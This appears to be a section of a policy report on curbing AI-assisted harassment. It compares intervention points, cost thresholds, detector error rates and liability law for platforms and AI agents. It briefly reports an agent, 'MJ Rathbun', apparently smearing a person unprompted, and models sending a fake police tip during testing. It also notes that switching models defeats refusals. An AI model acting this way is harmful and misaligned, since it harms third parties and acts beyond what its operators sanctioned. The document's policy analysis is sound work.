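Cutting off payments does most against services that sell attacks, and checks on new accounts do most against groups that need thousands of accounts. No company has found a good way to stop one person harassing one victim. The best place to intervene therefore depends on which kind of attacker is most common, which nobody knows.

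### Four intervention points and five attackers

The table rates each combination and gives the finding behind the rating. The ratings are judgements, because researchers measured different outcomes over different periods.

| | Person with a grudge | Paid service | Extortionist | Organised or state group | Agent acting unprompted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model suppliers | Medium: sexualised images on Grok probably fell sharply after xAI's restrictions | Low: switching to an open-weight model adds about $10 per campaign | Low: a $5 spending limit adds 3 to 25 cents per victim | Low: a refusal delayed the campaign against Takaichi by two weeks at most | Possibly high: if Rathbun's operator ordered no attack, nobody would have pushed past a refusal |
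| Payment companies | None for the KIRO 7 caller, who needed only a phone | High: vDOS's attacks fell by 40% after it lost PayPal accounts | Untested: removal firms accept bank transfers | Low: the governments behind the Iranian and Chinese campaigns had no sales to lose | None: Rathbun sold nothing |
| Hosts and platforms | Brief: attacks fell for up to six weeks after police seized booters' addresses | Low: 25 of 48 booters returned, half of those within 19 hours | Low: a copy of a delisted libel site stayed in Google's results | Medium: activity on Kiwi Farms halved | Untested: Rathbun's post stayed online |
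| Delivery limits and identity checks | Low: five messages a day fits within ordinary limits | Medium: account prices recovered when Google blocked cheap phone numbers | Medium for fake reviews: hotel reviews showed fewer signs of fakes where reviewers had to book | Medium: nine in ten of IntelEye's accounts didn't work | Low: laboratory agents struggled to open email accounts, but their owners could help |

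Each measure could reach a very different share of all attackers. Suppose that cutting off payments stops 40% of the attacks sold by paid services. The total falls by 20% if those services carry out half of all attacks, but by only 4% if they carry out a tenth.

The next table compares the intervention points on the other four measures.

| | Cost added to an attack | Time until attackers adapt | Harm to lawful users | Company's incentive to act |
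| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model suppliers | $12.50 to $50 per ban, but about $10 in total if the attacker will switch models | Almost none, if another model will do | Refused requests and closed accounts | Bad publicity, though victims are rarely customers |
| Payment companies | $12.50 in time, once, to learn to use Bitcoin | At least the seven weeks of the PayPal study | Lost income, sometimes without a hearing | Refunds and card-network fines |
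| Hosts and platforms | 47 cents per replaced post | Hours for a booter to return, about six weeks for attacks to recover | Lawful posts removed | Large fines over intimate images, but little pressure over other abuse |
| Delivery limits and identity checks | 26 cents per American phone check, perhaps $30 per rented credential | Months, in the case of Google accounts | People shut out or stripped of anonymity | Less spam, but fewer new users |

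Payment companies look like the best intervention point, partly because they can lose money by doing nothing. But that incentive came from brand owners' complaints and customers' refunds, and neither is likely when someone pays for a smear campaign.

### What the threshold model adds

The model's baseline attack costs $17 ($2 for the agent, $5 for accounts and $10 in expected penalty) and has a 50% chance of success, so the threshold is $34. The table shows how much four changes would reduce the number of attackers. It also covers attackers who use accounts they already own and attackers who never think about punishment.

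| | Baseline | Own accounts | No fear of punishment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share who attack before any change | 16.9% | 21.6% | 30.3% |
| Agent's bill doubles to $4 | 8% fewer | 10% fewer | 14% fewer |
| Accounts cost $10 more | 31% fewer | No change | 44% fewer |
| Expected penalty doubles to $20 | 31% fewer | 36% fewer | No change |
| Chance of success halves to 25% | 43% fewer | 40% fewer | 36% fewer |

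Doubling the agent's bill does little because the bill is a small part of the total cost. In the baseline, adding $10 to the cost of accounts has the same effect as adding $10 to the expected penalty. The expected penalty would rise by $10 if the chance of losing $10,000 went from one in 1,000 to one in 500.

Halving the chance of success is the only change that greatly reduces all three groups. It doubles the threshold, just as doubling every cost would. Hiding a smear from search results or filtering messages before the victim sees them could have this effect. Halving the chance of success is much harder with threats, because the attacker may need only one to get through.

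Attackers can also move from one column of the table to another. Suppose using his own account doubles an attacker's chance of being caught. That adds $10 to his expected penalty and saves him $5 on accounts, so he is better off buying accounts. If accounts then cost $10 more, he would switch to his own, and his total cost would rise by only $5. The number of attackers would fall by 18% instead of 31%, though the rest would be easier for police to trace.

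### A hundred innocent people for each abuser

Suppose a platform has a million accounts and one in 10,000 is abusive. A detector that catches 99% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 99 abusive accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, or about 100 innocent accounts for each abusive one. Catching the last 1% of abusive accounts would barely change that ratio. To flag only one innocent account per abusive one, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 10,000.

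If checking a flag takes five minutes of staff time at $25 an hour, checking them all costs about $21,000, or $212 for each abuser found. The abuser can replace the account and the post for 47 cents. The platform could save the $21,000 by banning everyone the detector flags, but if each wrongly banned user loses half an hour, their lost time is worth about $1,260 per abuser.

The platform would do much better to run the detector only on accounts that someone has reported. If one in ten of those is abusive, the same detector flags 11 abusers for each innocent person. But agents make false reports cheap to file, and if false reports reduced the abusive share to one in 100, the detector would again flag as many innocent people as abusers.

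### Who should have to act?

Economists often recommend placing a legal duty on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Spier and Van Loo (2025) point out in *Foundations for Platform Liability* that, in theory, this is the attacker. Refraining from posting a fake sex video costs the attacker nothing, while a platform has to pay for software or staff to find one. But attackers are often anonymous, beyond the reach of American courts or unable to pay for the harm they cause.

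*Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) sets out when the law should make someone other than the wrongdoer pay. The paper is about computer viruses, but its reasoning is general. If a delivery driver is easy to identify and can pay for any accident, the driver and the employer can settle in their contract who bears the risk, and the law need not make the employer liable. Harassment usually doesn't meet these conditions, because the attacker may be unknown or unable to pay, and the victim has no contract with the attacker or with the company that supplied the model.

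Lichtman and Posner then ask whether the third party could detect or prevent the harm. Even if it couldn't, liability might help by raising the price of a harmful activity and so reducing it. This second argument is weak for model suppliers, because doubling the price of an agent would deter only 8% of attackers in the baseline example, and every lawful customer would pay the higher price too.

A telephone company could catch crank callers by monitoring calling patterns, but Lichtman and Posner doubt it should be liable for them, because monitoring would invade customers' privacy and interfere with many legitimate calls. A duty to act only on extreme patterns, and only after the person receiving the calls complains, might avoid most of these problems. Hardly anyone has a good reason to call one number 600 times in a week, so the company would rarely block the wrong caller.

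Spier and Van Loo find the case for platform liability strongest when victims can't protect themselves by leaving the platform. The usual argument against liability is that platforms already have a commercial reason to keep users safe, but Spier and Van Loo argue that this reason largely disappears when the victim is a bystander. A woman can close her account on a social network and still suffer when others share a fake nude of her there, and the platform may even profit from the attention.

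Rosenzweig (2024) applies the same principle in *Content Moderation and the Least Cost Avoider* but would give significant responsibility to parties other than platforms. For harassment, the party that can act at the lowest cost varies with the stage of the attack. A platform can see 20 new accounts writing to the same person, while a model supplier may see one customer research that person and draft 150 messages. Neither can see which bank account receives the money for a paid attack.

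### What happens when companies are liable

American law gives platforms more protection against defamation claims than against copyright claims. A platform that hosts a pirated film is protected from lawsuits only if it didn't know about the film and removes it quickly once notified. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most claims over what their users write, with no such condition. Spier and Van Loo report that YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99% of them automated. They attribute the legal difference partly to Hollywood's political influence, which victims of defamation lacked.

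Liability also leads companies to remove lawful material. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) keeps a list of studies that have found this, most of them about copyright, probably because more data is available. Small companies that can't afford lawyers may be especially likely to do this. Tech Policy Press reports that most of the comments deleted from social media platforms in Germany, France and Sweden were legal. That is weaker evidence about liability, because platforms also delete legal comments that break their own rules.

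Lichtman and Posner accept that liable internet providers might drop risky customers, whose presence online also benefits other people. They compare this to restaurants, which bring trade to neighbouring shops. No city relaxes its health code for that reason, and a government worried about losing restaurants could subsidise them instead. The comparison works less well for speech. A restaurant meets the health code by cleaning its kitchen, but the cheapest way for a platform to avoid liability for a disputed accusation is to delete it, even if it is true.

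Recent rulings have gone in opposite directions. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court limited liability in a case between the internet provider Cox and Sony Music. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a provider is now liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. The ruling covers only copyright. If courts applied a similar test to harassment, the operator of a booter or a "nudify" site would probably be liable, while the provider of a general-purpose chatbot probably would not.

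The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, was much stricter in a case about a Romanian online marketplace. Someone had posted an advertisement there that falsely claimed a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. According to the law firm network GALA, the marketplace removed it quickly after she complained, but other websites had already copied it. The court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) requires marketplaces, before publishing advertisements, to identify those containing sensitive personal data and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent.

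This rule addresses the main weakness of takedowns, which is that they come after copies have spread. But a marketplace can't verify an advertiser without checking their identity, so the rule carries the same risks to anonymity as other identity checks. A duty to check before publication would also burden a social network that publishes millions of posts a day far more than a site that sells advertisements.

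### Who answers for an agent?

The security expert Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat an AI agent as acting for whoever deploys it. Otherwise companies could escape responsibility by replacing employees with software. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and lost the case. Under Schneier's rule, MJ Rathbun's operator would be responsible for the attack on Shambaugh even if the operator had not ordered it.

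*How to Count AIs* (2026) objects that punishing a person deters nothing if they could not practicably have prevented the harm. That objection is weak in the Rathbun case, because the operator could easily have supervised the agent more closely. Shambaugh's practical problem would be finding the operator to sue.

Criminal law may also leave a gap. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. Any harassment law that requires intent would raise the same difficulty. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc also reports that Anthropic's models sent a fake tip to police during testing, so an agent could plausibly make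 a false report to the authorities.

Several American proposals would make it easier to hold someone responsible, but some fit harassment better than others. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*), but it would not help someone whom an agent smears using public information. Stanciuc reports that a broader draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), which matters here because harassment victims are nearly always third parties.

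Mondaq describes a Senate draft that would let people sue developers over reputational injury and psychological anguish, which are the main harms of harassment. The White House's framework for AI legislation would instead stop states from holding developers liable for how other people misuse their models, according to the National Law Review. The administration argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules.

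The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would divide liability between the developer of an AI system and the "deployer" who uses it. Developers would be liable for defective designs and missing warnings, and deployers for intentional misuse or substantial changes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* says a victim could sue the deployer instead if the developer was insolvent or out of reach. Harassment victims usually have the opposite problem, because they can easily find a developer such as OpenAI but not its anonymous customer.

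The bill would also void contracts that unreasonably limit liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, complains that developers routinely use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies, which can do little to test or fix the model. Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits. That could pressure a company like DeepSeek, but it would not affect open-weight models that attackers had already downloaded.

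Courts have gone further when a company's own AI publishes the falsehood. Schneier describes a German ruling in June 2026 that Google is liable for its AI search summaries, even though users can check them. In July an American court refused to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Neither ruling settles whether a supplier is liable when a customer asks for a smear and posts it elsewhere. The rulings are more relevant when a chatbot repeats an attacker's lies about someone.

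Lawsuits are also a poor way to help someone who never learns who attacked them. Haykel (2025), in *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net*, compares ordinary liability with two alternatives: giving companies immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits, and compensating victims from a fund without anyone having to prove fault. The fund would help victims of anonymous agents fastest, but if every company paid the same amount into it, none would have a financial reason to prevent further attacks.

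A modest rule would require suppliers to keep records that can link an agent to a customer, and to investigate when a victim complains. This would raise the expected penalty for harassers, which, judging by the model, would probably deter them far more than a higher token price. Suppliers also wouldn't have to guess the purpose of every request. The records could put dissidents and other customers with good reason to hide at risk, so investigators should need a court order to see them.

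### Should companies combine measures?

The model strongly supports combining measures. If accounts cost $10 more, the expected penalty doubled and the chance of success halved, the threshold would rise from $34 to $148. The share of people with a grudge who attack would fall by 73%, to 4.5%, compared with a 43% fall from the best single measure. About two and a half times as many people would still attack as did by hand.

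Measures can also work together to make it harder for attackers to switch methods. An attacker who uses his own account to avoid buying expensive ones is easier for police to trace, so account checks work better when police follow up complaints. Similarly, a ban by one model supplier is more effective if that supplier warns the others.

The first argument against using every check is that many innocent people would have to go through them all. Suppose each of the million users in the earlier example spends two minutes on an identity check. At $25 an hour, their time is worth about $833,000, or $8,300 for each of the 100 abusers. If the platform used four checks and each wrongly rejected a different 1% of legitimate users, it would shut out about 40,000 people.

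Abusers can often buy a way past the checks for less than a dollar, but an honest person without a phone is unlikely to turn to a black-market seller. Heavier checks can also drive amateurs to hire professionals, as spam filters did. Combining checks could therefore inconvenience mostly ordinary users while bringing more business to a few criminal suppliers.

Most of that burden comes from checking everyone. If the platform gave the two-minute check only to the 10,098 accounts its detector flagged, the users' time would be worth about $8,400, or $85 per abuser, roughly a hundredth of the cost of checking everyone. It could then reserve stricter measures, such as a sending limit or a ban, for accounts that fail the check or keep writing to someone who has complained.

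This approach lets the first few messages through. It also works poorly against a man who writes to his former partner under his own name, because he can pass any identity check. A block might stop him on one platform, but he could still telephone her or write to her employer, and only the police could act against all of it.
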